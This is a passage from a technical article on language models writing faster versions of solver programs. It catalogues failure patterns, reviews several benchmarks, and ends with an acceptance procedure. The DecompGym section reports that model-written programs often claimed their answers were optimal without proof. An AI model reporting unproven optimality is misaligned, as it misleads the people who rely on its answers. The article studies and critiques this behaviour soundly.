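`AddCircuit` is a native feature, and the script flags any program that newly uses it, so Pattern B includes programs that followed the recommendation. The paper describes the pattern as rare but crippling, yet it covers only twelve programs, of which four regressed and three improved. When such a rewrite fails, it is more likely to time out than to return a wrong answer. The pattern appears in code as a large constant multiplied by `(1 - x)`, or as a variable for every square or pair where the plain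 version needed far fewer.

### C: seeded candidates

In pattern C, the program computes a candidate answer and passes it to CP-SAT as a hint or an equality. The knight's tour program, whose share of correct answers rose from 0.067 to 0.567, used equalities. It built the tour with Warnsdorff's rule, which always moves the knight to the square with the fewest onward moves, and tried again from different starts when it got stuck. If the puzzle had asked for the tour with the lowest objective value instead of any tour, the same equalities would have fixed the objective at this tour's value.

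Wang and colleagues say the risk comes mainly from equalities, but they report results for hints and equalities together. The average gain of 3.1 points is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous equalities are in practice.

Better evidence comes from *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), in which three reasoning models wrote programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. In 85% of cases, the model did some of the solving in its written reasoning before it produced the program, and it often reached a complete answer. Most programs still searched from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran made some use of that answer. The table covers the cases in which the answer from the reasoning was wrong.

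| How the program used the wrong answer | Programs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it | 19 | 0 |
| Fixed some of its decisions in the code | 13 | 1 |
| Used it only to guide the search | 2 | 2 |
| Searched independently | 84 | 32% |

Fixing a decision in the code is like adding an equality constraint, while guiding the search is like giving the solver a hint. The results fit this comparison, although two programs are too few to establish anything about hints. Searching independently did not always prevent errors either. In 37 of the 84 cases, the program reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning, possibly because the model had misunderstood the problem both times.

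When the answer from the reasoning was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93% of the time. Testing a program on a case that the model can solve in its reasoning will therefore not show which kind it is. Amonkar and colleagues' remedy was to replace the numbers in the problem with placeholders and supply the real values only when the program runs. This removed 97% of the solving in the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Wang and colleagues' language models already worked this way, because each program had to handle many instances. The models could still write code that computed a candidate, but could not copy in an answer they had found themselves.

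A reviewer can search for variables set equal to the output of a helper function, perhaps named something like `greedy` or `construct_tour`, and change each equality to a hint.

### D: lost completeness

In pattern D, the faster version of a plain Python program replaces a complete search with one that can miss answers, such as a random search or one that stops after a fixed number of steps. If such a search finds nothing, an answer may still exist.

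The paper's example is the anti-magic square, a grid of numbers whose row, column and diagonal totals must all differ and form an unbroken sequence. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain program tried every arrangement for the smallest case and swapped numbers at random for the others. The faster program dropped the exhaustive search and chose 85% of its swaps from lines whose totals were repeated or too extreme. This can bring the search close to a solution quickly and then trap it there. The share of correct answers fell from 0.826 to 0.087.

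Losing the exhaustive search probably explains little of this. A computer can try all 362,880 arrangements of a three-by-three grid in seconds, but a four-by-four grid has about 21 trillion. Both programs relied on random swaps for anything larger than three by three, so the new way of choosing swaps is more likely the cause. The figures are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper lists 38 wrong answers from the plain program on this problem. At a success rate of 0.826, 38 wrong answers would require at least 218 instances of this puzzle, but all 100 problems together have only 2,565.

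Across the 48 programs with pattern D, losses and gains cancelled out. Random search is often a sensible way to find a decent answer when a complete search would run out of time, which may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 3.7 points. It did worst when it limited the number of steps, and five of the twelve programs with such a limit regressed. Besides step limits, signs of pattern D include calls to Python's `random` module and the removal of code that tried all permutations or stored the results of smaller cases.

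### E: an assumed optimum

The bus-driver program that fixed the number of shifts belongs to pattern E. The plain MiniZinc version let the total range upwards from a lower bound in the data and asked for the smallest. The faster version allowed only one total:

```
var min_num_shifts..num_shifts: total_shifts;       % plain version
var min_num_shifts..min_num_shifts: total_shifts;   % faster version
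```

It then searched for any solution with that total. The share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.083. The remaining correct answers presumably come from instances where the lower bound is achievable.

In the shift problem, the same mistake takes a change of one symbol in the counting bound of two shifts (six tasks, three per shift):

```
constraint sum(x) >= 2;   % true of every valid plan
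constraint sum(x) = 2;    % true of no valid plan
```

With the second line, the solver reports INFEASIBLE.

Now suppose task 2 no longer needs cover. The counting argument still gives 2, since five tasks divided by three is more than one, and B and C can cover all five. The second line would be correct for this data. A developer who tested the program only on days like this would see it run faster and return the right answer.

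The average loss of 33.4 points for pattern E comes almost entirely from one of the two programs it covers. The bus-driver program lost about 67 points, so the other hardly changed.

False claims of optimality are more common in work on decomposition, a family of methods that split a large problem into smaller ones and combine the results. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to write such solvers for 81 tasks. One of the methods, column generation, suits problems like cutting rolls of paper. There are too many possible cutting patterns to list, so the program starts with a few and adds promising ones. A missing pattern might still improve on the best combination of those listed, so the program has to rule that out before claiming that its answer is optimal.

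A language model that read the code rejected 108 attempts for not following the required method. In 96 of them, the program reported its answer as optimal without proof. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of those 96. Still, 93 of the 108 rejected programs returned a valid answer within 1% of the best, and would have passed a test of their output. The false claim of optimality would matter only on data where the answer was further from the best.

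In MiniZinc code, pattern E appears as `solve satisfy` where the plain version had `solve minimize` or `solve maximize`. A comment that mentions a "known optimum" is also suspect unless someone can say who proved it.

### F: excess machinery

Extra constraints can overload a solver even when they are true. In the puzzle Numberlink, the player joins pairs of matching numbers on a grid with paths that do not cross. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain MiniZinc model was 40 lines long, and the version meant to be faster was 156. The longer version recorded how far along its path each square lies and from which of four directions the path enters it. It also coloured the grid like a chessboard and added the constraint that every step along a path changes colour.

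That fact is true, and it might save the solver some searching. But each such addition applies to every square, and often to every path, so the model grows quickly once MiniZinc translates it into simple constraints. CP-SAT could not load the result within 256 seconds on four of six instances. The share of correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.00, so the other two instances also failed, for reasons that remain unexplained. The six instances may be only a sample, because the paper's audit lists 56 wrong answers on the same problem from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone.

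Pattern F is the most frequent of the six and has the most mixed results, with 20 programs improved and 18 regressed. The median speed-up was 1.17 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek-V3.2's programs slowed to 0.90 times their original speed. Users can recognize the pattern by a file at least 50% longer than the plain one, with many constraints labelled "redundant" or "stronger propagation" in the comments. Since these constraints are optional, the user can switch them off one group at a time and keep those that help.

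### Why repair rounds tend to keep the flaw

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, letting the language model repair its code for up to four rounds did little to correct programs written with the efficiency prompt. Average correctness rose from 45.4% to 46.8% with the OR-Tools interface and fell from 43.1% to 42.9% in plain Python, where repair fixed 89 instances and broke 99. Repair did not make the programs faster either. With the OR-Tools interface, 52% of the instances solved both before and after repair ran slower afterwards.

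One reason is that a wrong answer usually passes the tests between rounds if it arrives quickly and in the right format, so no repair begins. The same happens with the plain prompt.

A program that is too slow goes back to the language model for repair, but the feedback encourages more of the speed-ups that caused the trouble. For Python, the repair prompt repeats the original advice on efficiency. For MiniZinc, it suggests tighter bounds, redundant constraints and "any other tricks that narrow the search space". The model also receives its previous code and builds on it. In the bus-driver case, the fixed number of shifts appears in the final repaired version.

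Feedback that a program is too slow can also be the wrong diagnosis. If a false bound has made a problem infeasible, the program may fail the 30-second test because it has no answer to return. The repair prompt is then a request for a more efficient model. In an experiment described in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), open-source language models fixed fewer bugs when people confidently told them the wrong location than when the models had to find the cause themselves.

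Repair works much better when the feedback identifies the fault. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on short Python exercises. The models usually fixed undefined names, which the error message points out. They had the most trouble with failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the feedback on a rejected method described what was wrong with it, and the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When an answer was merely not good enough, the feedback said only that it had to improve, and the models succeeded much less often.

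Repair can also introduce new faults. In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked solvers through many revisions and found that a revision often fixed some instances and broke others. Two solvers that had handled all five test instances handled none after a large rewrite. The team reduced the problem by allowing only smaller changes as more instances passed. New faults may describe what happened to plain Python in Wang and colleagues' experiment better than the idea that repair preserves the flaw. Wang and colleagues infer that idea from answers before and after repair, and the 99 newly broken instances suggest that repair changed a good deal of code.

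### Whether substitution is to blame

Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a language model replaces the solver's own machinery with unverified bounds, fixed values or a different algorithm. The individual cases mostly fit this conclusion, but the totals support it only weakly. Across the six patterns, 50 programs improved and 41 regressed, counting a program once for each pattern it matches. Only patterns A and E have a negative average, and the average for E comes from a single program.

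The authors acknowledge that their script marks patterns but does not prove causes. It marks pattern A whenever a comment contains the words "upper bound", whether or not the bound is true. It can also miss a false bound that has no comment.

The six patterns leave much of DeepSeek-V3.2's loss unexplained. With the OR-Tools interface, it lost an average of 6.6 points on 99 problems, or about 650 points in total. The 19 programs with pattern A lost about 127 points between them, a fifth of the total, while the programs with patterns B and C gained on average. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from programs in which the script found none of the six patterns. Pattern A programs also regressed no more often than the rest, at 21% compared with the roughly 27% that seems typical of DeepSeek-V3.2's OR-Tools programs with the efficiency prompt.

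Some of the loss may be unrelated to the speed-ups, because a different prompt produces a different program, which may drop a rule that the first one included. To measure this, one could reword the plain prompt without mentioning efficiency and count how many programs regress. A more direct test would be to delete the suspect lines from a program that regressed and run it again. The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes neither test.

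The patterns also do not separate native features from hand-written substitutes. Pattern B includes `AddCircuit`, pattern C includes hints, and pattern F consists largely of implied constraints, which the solver's documentation recommends. The knight's tour program gained 50 points from a hand-written substitute.

Whether a proposed speed-up can change the answer matters more than who wrote it. An added equality, a false bound or an incomplete search can lose the right answer however good the solver is, so a speed-up of this kind needs a proof that it doesn't. A hint or a clumsy but equivalent rewrite at worst makes the solver slower. Most of this follows from logic, without any statistics.

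Language models' error rate on this work is changing quickly. The three models that Wang and colleagues tested date from late 2025. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had written acceptable decomposition solvers for all 81 tasks on the first attempt. The tasks are standard and of moderate size, and the solvers still use Gurobi for the smaller problems. But the model has to write the code that passes information between those problems and the rule for when to stop, and a mistake in either can produce a plausible wrong answer.

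## When a custom algorithm is worth the risk

The case for relying on a solver depends on the solver finishing. Wang, Song and colleagues excluded from their benchmark the 44% of instances that their reference solver could not settle in time. On instances like those, a plain formulation may return a poor plan or none, so a custom algorithm that quickly finds a good plan may be more useful, even if it cannot prove that the plan is the best.

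### When the solver runs out of time

*FrontierOR* (Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on such cases. Its 180 tasks come from published papers in operations research, the field that studies planning and resource problems. Each task has five large instances, typically with about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. As a reference, the team ran a plain Gurobi formulation on each of these for up to an hour. In 471 of the 900 runs (52.3%), Gurobi found a plan but could not prove it optimal. The median gap in those runs was 24.3%, so if the best plan found cost $1,000,000, Gurobi could not rule out one costing $757,000.

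Other counts are a little lower. A caption in the same paper gives 48.1%, and *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) gives 46%. All the counts are for Gurobi running on a single processor core. Gurobi can use many cores, so a company with a larger machine would probably see fewer unfinished runs.

Custom algorithms can clearly help here. Kong and colleagues also reimplemented the algorithms that experts had designed for each problem in the source papers. On 63% of the large instances, these algorithms came within 1% of Gurobi's answer, or beat it, in no more time than Gurobi took. It is still unclear how often a language model can write an algorithm that good.

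The benchmark judges language models by the same standard. Let $f$ be the cost of the program's plan and $t$ its running time, and let $f_G$ and $t_G$ be Gurobi's. For a problem that minimises cost, the program succeeds if its plan is feasible and

$$
\frac{f - f_G}{|f_G|} \le 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \le t_G .
$$

Suppose Gurobi stops after an hour with a plan that costs 1,000. A program that returns a plan after twenty minutes succeeds if the plan costs 1,009 but fails if it costs 1,011. If Gurobi instead proves its plan optimal in 30 seconds, a program that takes 31 seconds to find the same plan fails.

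This standard is strict on easy instances and fairly lenient on hard ones. When Gurobi's plan is far from the best, a program can come within 1% of it without finding a good plan. The generated programs may also call Gurobi, so on an instance where the reference run used the full hour, a program could in principle succeed by running the same formulation for 55 minutes.

### What models achieve in one attempt

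Each language model received a plain-language description and the file formats, and wrote a complete Python program. The model had up to five attempts to fix crashes. The program had to solve a tiny instance to within 10% before the team ran it on the large ones. The table shows six of the twelve models, including two that Wang, Song and colleagues also tested. The last column covers the 50 hardest tasks.

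| Model | Feasible | Within 1% of Gurobi | Also as fast | Also as fast, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% | 9% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

Claude Fable 5 did better on the hard tasks than overall because Gurobi used nearly all its time on them. The table implies that on the other 130 tasks, Claude's answers were good enough on about 63% of instances, but both good enough and as fast as Gurobi's on only about 34%. A user with one of those easier problems would often have done better with Gurobi.

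The model may have seen some of the source papers in training. Given only a title, it recalled specific details of the algorithm for 103 of the 180 papers. Excluding the tasks from those papers raised its success rate from 39% to 42%, so memory does not explain its lead. Its success rate fell to 22% when it was compared with the experts' algorithms instead of Gurobi.

Older models mostly passed the whole problem to Gurobi, as LLaMA-4-Maverick did in 151 of 152 classified programs. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and some other recent models more often combined their own search with solver calls or used local search, which improves a plan by changing small parts of it. Kong and colleagues suggest that stronger models choose a method to suit the problem. Stronger models are also better at programming in general, so the choice of method may explain only part of their lead.

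Few of the faulty programs failed because of the search itself. The most common errors were wrong or missing constraints and output in the wrong format, followed by ordinary programming mistakes. In one task, a power company decides when to switch its generators on. Qwen3.8-Max's program limited how fast output could rise from one period to the next but omitted the limit for the first period, when every generator starts from zero. Its plan had a generator producing 166.88 units at start-up, when the limit was 140. Such a mistake is just as likely in a plain formulation.

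These counts probably understate how weak the searches are, because they count only faulty programs, and a search can work as written and still return a poor plan. In a problem that involved choosing which of 500 places to visit within a time limit, Claude Opus 4.6's search returned valid routes that collected 7% to 20% less prize money than Gurobi's.

Giving models the correct mathematical formulation did not reliably help. Five models tried 50 tasks with and without it, and succeeded on average 28% of the time with it and 29% without. Claude Fable 5's success rate rose 9 points with the formulation, while GPT-5.3-Codex's fell 8. With one program per task, some of this variation is chance, but a correct formulation does not guarantee a good algorithm.

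### What more attempts add

Kong and colleagues also tried test-time evolution, the kind of loop that FunSearch uses, on the 50 hard tasks. They compared Evolution of Heuristics with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and CORAL, which uses several agents with a shared memory. All three started from Claude Fable 5's program, and GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the revisions. Each system could test 20 candidates per task on one large instance, and the team then ran the best candidate on the four held-out instances.

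| System | Success on the development instance | Success on held-out instances | Tasks that improved | Tasks that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 50% | 51% | – | – |
| OpenEvolve | 96% | 76% | 23 | 9 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 94% | 76% | 21 | 10 |
| CORAL | 98% | 78% | 22 | 7 |

CORAL's small lead is weak evidence that it is the best system, because the statistical uncertainty is much larger than the differences between the systems and several of the benchmark's authors helped develop CORAL. The overall gain of about 25 points is much more reliable. It is also striking, because GPT-5.6-Sol working alone had succeeded on only 9% of these instances. Being able to test each program seems to have mattered more than the model's ability to write a good one unaided.

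Between 7 and 10 of the 50 tasks got worse on the held-out instances. Before evolution, one program for a cutting problem succeeded on all four held-out instances. Afterwards it still worked on the development instance but ran past the one-hour limit on all four held-out ones. In a problem about assigning ships to berths, the gap on the development instance shrank from 9.5% to 2.5%, but three of the four held-out answers moved outside the 1% limit. A third program gained a fallback that kept tasks in a valid order but ignored some limits on shared resources, and it returned an invalid plan on one held-out instance.

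Choosing a program based on a single instance makes this kind of failure more likely. Testing on several development instances of different sizes and shapes would probably catch many of these regressions. A user can also keep the old program and run it whenever the new one times out or returns an invalid plan.

### When revisions undo earlier progress

A coding assistant usually revises one program repeatedly instead of keeping many competing programs, so a bad revision can easily undo earlier progress. *HeuriGym* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this way of working on nine less familiar problems, such as pairing airline crews with flights. A model writes a complete program, gets its results on about five small instances, and tries again. The final test uses instances at least ten times larger.

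The score combines yield, the share of instances with a feasible answer, with quality, the average ratio of an expert's cost to the program's cost on those instances. (Each ratio counts as at most 1, so beating the expert earns nothing extra.)

$$
\text{QYI} = \frac{2 \times \text{quality} \times \text{yield}}{\text{quality} + \text{yield}}
$$

A program that gives excellent answers (quality 0.9) on fewer than half the instances (yield 0.45) scores 0.6. The best models of mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 0.6, while the expert scored 1.

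Progress is slow partly because a revision that fixes some instances often breaks others, which Cao and colleagues call feasibility oscillation. In their example, a program handles two of five instances, 1 and 4. The first revision fixes instances 2 and 5 but breaks instance 1. The total rises from two to three, which hides the loss. The next revision handles all five, and the one after that breaks instance 4.

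The team measured the size of each revision by splitting the old and new versions of the program into overlapping runs of five code tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and calculating the share of runs that appeared in only one version. A score of 0 means almost no change and 1 means a complete rewrite. The two programs that went from handling all five instances to handling none scored 0.56 and 0.83.

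Their system, DiSH, tells the model how much it may change, depending on how many instances already have a feasible answer:

| Instances with a feasible answer | What the model may change |
|---|---|
| Under 40% | Anything, including the whole algorithm |
| 40% to under 80% | Mainly individual rules; the whole algorithm only if it seems wrong for the problem |
| 80% to under 100% | Numerical settings, and rules that directly affect the failing instances |
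| 100% | Normally nothing; a numerical setting if the benefit is clear and the change is safe |

The model may fix plain coding errors at any stage. DiSH also groups similar failures and shows the model one example from each group. In records from five methods, nearly 70,000 failures fell into 53 patterns, so most of the ordinary feedback was repetitive. At the end, DiSH delivers the version that handled the most development instances, which may not be the latest.

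The next table shows the effect of each of the two ideas separately. "Kept all" is the share of runs that kept handling every instance once they had first done so. The score is the QYI on held-out instances, as a percentage.

| Method | Ended with all feasible | Kept all | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeuriGym's ordinary feedback | 55.2% | 40.0% | 67.4 |
| Grouped failures only | 55.6% | 46.6% | 69.0 |
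| Limited changes only | 91.4% | 92.3% | 76.4 |
| Both (best version) | 92.9% | 94.2% | 80.3 |

The jump in the "kept all" column is partly a result of the design, because DiSH tells the model not to change a fully working program. The held-out score is better evidence, and limiting changes alone raised it by 9 points. The same rule leaves the model little freedom to look for better answers once every development instance has a feasible one, which Cao and colleagues list as the system's main limitation. Success on five small instances also did not guarantee success on larger ones, and even the best version returned no valid answer on about 15% of the held-out instances.

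The experiment used fairly small or old models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and stronger models may need less restraint. But anyone can apply the basic rule in an ordinary chat by asking for a rewrite while most tests fail and for only small edits once most pass.

### Short deadlines

A custom algorithm can also help when an answer is needed within seconds. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave programs ten seconds per instance on 36 classic problems, too little for an exact solution in most cases. For comparison, the researchers took about half an hour per problem to choose and tune an existing solver. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the best known answer, and invalid or late answers scored 0.

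In one attempt, the best model scored 0.65, below the existing solvers' 0.80. FunSearch, running OpenAI's o3-mini for 64 rounds, scored 0.84. But its programs returned valid answers on every test instance for only 50% of the problems, compared with 61% for the solvers. A company that needs a usable plan every morning might reasonably choose the solvers despite their lower average score.

The programs also used solvers more as development went on. With a simpler method that repeatedly improved the best program so far, the share of programs that called a general solver such as OR-Tools rose to 25% by the final round. None of the programs called LKH, a specialised program for the travelling salesman problem, although the researchers had chosen it for their own comparison.

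### Results from newer models

The models in *CO-Bench* and *HeuriGym* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do considerably better on some problems. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested models on inventory control, queueing networks and choosing which products to offer. With a single prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol matched or beat the best method from recent papers on almost every instance. This held even when it had to write a general algorithm before seeing any test instances. Performance also rose sharply between models released less than eight months apart.

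The same model succeeded on only 22% of instances in *FrontierOR*, where both the problems and the test conditions were different. Baek gave the model a Python sandbox, so it could run and test its ideas before answering. In *FrontierOR*, it could rerun its program only to fix crashes.

The most impressive result so far comes from an agent that had hours to experiment. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a scheduling problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. Each job visits every machine in a fixed order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. The longest job takes 522,298 time units by itself, so no schedule can finish sooner.

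In its best session, the agent started with a simple schedule that finished at 593,321. It wrote four programs to shorten this, which together saved fewer than 500 units. After 42 minutes it changed the formulation. The machines stood idle about 90% of the time, while every job was busy for at least 91% of it. The agent therefore fixed a target finishing time $T$ and gave every operation a window in which to start:

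$$
\text{earliest start} \;\le\; \text{start} \;\le\; \text{earliest start} + (T - L_j)
$$

Here $L_j$ is the total working time of job $j$, and the earliest start assumes that the job never waits. If a job needs 90 hours and the target is 100, it has 10 hours to spare, so an operation that could start at hour 30 can start as late as hour 40. Any schedule that keeps to these windows meets the target, so the program only has to remove clashes on the machines while keeping each job's operations in order. Whenever it succeeded, it lowered the target and continued.

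The program found a schedule of 527,000 about 77 minutes into the session, which lasted 102 minutes in all and cost about $10 in model usage. The researchers then reran the program with more computing power and compared it with commercial solvers:

| Method | Computing budget | Finishing time | Above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP Optimizer | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 543,034 | 3.97% |
| Hexaly | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 539,566 | 3.31% |
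| OptalCP (previous record) | 180 minutes, 16 workers | 533,080 | 2.06% |
| Agent's program | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 525,515 | 0.62% |

Without any changes, the program also beat the previous records on the other nine instances in the same family. On two of them it reached the lower bound, which proves those schedules optimal. A custom search can therefore sometimes prove that its answer is optimal, if a simple bound happens to equal the best answer.

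Albrecht and colleagues chose problems on which commercial solvers' solutions were often far from the lower bound, and ran CP Optimizer and Hexaly with standard formulations and default settings. The results are therefore strong evidence that custom code can beat solvers on problems where solvers perform poorly, but they reveal little about how often such problems arise. In another set of problems, where robots carry jobs between machines, the agent's program set new records on seven of ten instances in one group, but CP Optimizer did better in a group where machine time mattered much more than travel time.

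Results also varied a lot between sessions. On one problem, the previous record was 412 (lower is better). Only two of twelve sessions beat it, with 404 and 411. The median was 418 and the worst was 479.

A problem's size is not in itself a reason to use generated code. In *FrontierCO*, Feng and colleagues compared 16 machine-learning methods, including language-model agents, with the best conventional solvers on problems such as travelling salesman tours of up to ten million places. The conventional solvers generally did better, and their lead grew on very large instances. Experts have spent decades improving specialised software for famous problems like the travelling salesman. Generated code has a better chance on an unusual problem for which the only alternative is a general solver.

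### Why the two sides reach different conclusions

Suppose the cheapest rota for a hospital costs $1,000,000 and a program returns one that costs $1,005,000. Wang, Song and colleagues would count this as wrong, because their checker compares the cost with the optimum. *FrontierOR* would count it as a success if Gurobi had found the cheapest rota and the program was at least as fast. *FrontierOR* also has harder instances. A solver could solve fewer than half of them within an hour, but all of those in the first benchmark within minutes. Native features can therefore be the better choice on the first benchmark and custom algorithms on *FrontierOR*.

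Many of the best programs in *FrontierOR* combine hand-written algorithms with native solver features. For a routing problem with 500 places to choose from, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that found a good route with its own search and passed it to Gurobi as a starting point. The program added constraints against disconnected routes only when a Gurobi solution violated them. Its answers were within 0.01% of the reference on all five large instances.

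In a bin-packing task, GPT-5.3-Codex gave Gurobi a variable for each type of item in each bin and needed 306 seconds to find a plan with 53 bins. GPT-5.6-Sol used column generation, which starts with a few packing patterns and adds promising ones. It found an equally good plan in under 7 seconds, while the reference took 162 seconds. Gurobi still did the optimisation in each step, but the model's code determined which smaller problems it solved.

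A solver can also show how good a custom answer is. In the shift problem, suppose a custom search returns A, B and D at a cost of 4. The linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 3, so the manager knows, without having to trust the search, that a better plan could save at most 1. Albrecht and colleagues used CP-SAT in this way to calculate lower bounds for the robot problems.

The FrontierOR Challenge, a competition in early 2027, will test how well such programs do without Gurobi. Programs in the main track may use only open-source software such as OR-Tools, with time limits of 10 seconds to 5 minutes per instance. The first stage has 60 problems from the benchmark with hidden instances, and the final in February has new problems. The score depends on the quality of the answer, and running time only breaks ties.

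### Conditions for choosing

The first thing to try is the baseline model with safe native features, on full-size data and within the job's time limit. If the solver proves an optimum in time, a custom algorithm could only save computing time. If a gap remains, it sets an upper limit on the possible savings. On a $1,000,000 plan, a gap of 0.5% is worth at most $5,000, which may not pay for the development, while a gap of 24.3% could be worth up to $243,000. The real saving may be much smaller, because the bound may be weak. In the shift problem, the best plan costs 3 and the relaxation gives 2.5, which leaves a gap of 17% even though no cheaper plan exists.

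Some users need a proof more than a quick answer. A company that tells a customer "no schedule can meet your deadline" needs a complete search or a valid bound, because a custom search can miss a schedule that exists. For a daily delivery plan, a route within 1% of the best is usually good enough. For a well-known problem, users should also look for existing specialised software before asking a model to write new code.

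A custom algorithm also needs a checker that shares no code with it, tests every rule and recalculates the cost. Before relying on their checkers, Albrecht and colleagues tested them on deliberately corrupted schedules. If nobody can write such a checker, perhaps because a manager knows the rules but has never written them down, the user has no safe way to tell whether the program works.

Finally, the user needs to be able to run many sessions. If each session has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent sessions succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With two successes in twelve, as in the example with the record of 412, $p$ is about 1/6. The chance of at least one success is then 17% with one session, 60% with five and 84% with ten. Running many sessions is easier to justify when the resulting program will run every day on similar data than when the user needs a single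 plan.

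## Deciding whether to accept a faster version

Deciding whether to replace the baseline with a language model's faster version requires evidence about both its answers and its running times, from instances that were not used to write it. This applies whether the new version uses native solver features or a search the model wrote itself.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Divide the available instances into three groups: development instances, whose results the language model may see; validation instances, for choosing among candidate versions; and test instances, for use once at the end. Give each group a similar mix of quick and slow cases, including some that have no solution.
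2. Run each candidate on the development instances and check every answer by fixing its values in the baseline model. If the problem has an objective, also compare the cost with the baseline's proven optimum. If the candidate reports that no solution exists, run the baseline to find out.
3. Check the remaining candidates in the same way on the validation instances and time them against the baseline, on the same machine with the same solver settings. Keep the fastest. If that is the baseline, stop there.
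4. Check and time the chosen version on the test instances. Reject it if it gives a wrong answer or brings no useful gain.
5. In daily use, keep checking the answers. Run the baseline whenever the new version times out, fails the check or reports that no solution exists.

The baseline has to confirm every report of infeasibility, because these reports contain no values to check. A proof from the solver would not help, since it would cover only the rewritten model.

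Valid answers that cost more than necessary are harder to catch than invalid ones. In the shift problem, the version that forces shift D on returns a valid plan, so it passes the daily check. Using the baseline to search for a cheaper plan would expose the error, but doing this for every answer could take as long as solving the problem with the baseline. The earlier comparison with proven optima therefore has to catch most errors of this kind.

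### Trying it on eight problems

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar procedure on eight problems from CSPLib, including assigning aircraft to flights, loading a ship and ordering cars on an assembly line. In each run, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 100 attempts to rewrite a baseline model for CP-SAT. The LLM could change the variables and constraints completely, as long as the input and output formats stayed the same.

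The team used only instances that had a solution and that the baseline solved in 1 to 300 seconds. They sorted these into eight groups by running time and took one for training, one for validation and two for testing from each group. Each problem therefore had 8 training, 8 validation and 16 test instances.

After each attempt, the system checked the answers on the training instances against the baseline's. It saved each valid version that was faster than all earlier ones. At the end, it timed the saved versions and the baseline on the validation instances, and the fastest went on to the test. A time-out counted as twice the time limit, a convention known as PAR-2.

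The experiment compared ten ways of choosing which earlier attempts the language model sees in its next prompt. With three runs for each combination of method and problem, this made 240 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| A rewrite that was faster on the test instances | 144 |
| The baseline, because no rewrite beat it in validation | 67 |
| A rewrite that won in validation but brought no gain on the test instances | 29 |

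Average speed-ups ranged from 1.55 to 2.26 across the methods. None of the 173 selected rewrites returned an invalid answer or wrongly reported infeasibility on a test instance, though six timed out at least once. These problems have no objective to optimize, so any valid answer is correct, and the check did not have to assess the quality of valid answers.

This is a far better record than that of the programs Wang and colleagues studied. Filtering for correct answers, which those programs mostly lacked, probably explains much of the difference. With each of the ten methods, fewer than half of the language model's proposals returned valid answers on all the training instances in time.

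Validation also made the average test result better for all ten methods than it would have been if the system had returned the fastest version in training, as many similar systems do. On one problem, covering arrays, the training instances were so easy that the baseline typically solved all eight in 24 seconds. Many versions that were fast in training timed out on the larger validation instances, so the system returned the baseline instead.

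Even so, 29 of the 173 rewrites that were faster in validation, or about one in six, were no faster on new instances. A developer who stopped after validation would have accepted all 29.

Some problems hardly improved. For balanced incomplete block designs, a type of plan for experiments, only 19 of 3,000 proposals gave valid answers on every training instance within the time limit. Most of the proposals added a symmetry-breaking rule that orders the columns of a table. Such rules are standard, but some of these tables had 2,744 columns, and enforcing the order may have taken more work than it saved in the search.

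### The 250-fold speed-up

One run produced a version that solved the covering array instances 250.7 times as fast as the baseline. A covering array is a compact plan for testing combinations. Suppose a software team has three on/off settings and time for four tests. For every pair of settings, the tests must include all four combinations of values. This plan does so:

| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
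|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The baseline directly requires all four combinations of values to appear in the tests. The fast version encodes each pair of values as a number from 0 to 3, the first value plus twice the second, and requires this number to increase from each test to the next. Four increasing whole numbers from 0 to 3 can only be 0, 1, 2 and 3, so all four combinations appear.

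For a single pair of settings, this rule is harmless symmetry breaking, because the order of the tests does not matter. But the published program appears to apply it to every pair at once. The rule then requires the values of B to run 0, 0, 1, 1 for the pair A and B, but 0, 1, 0, 1 for the pair B and C. B cannot follow both sequences, so the solver would report INFEASIBLE even though the table shows a valid plan.

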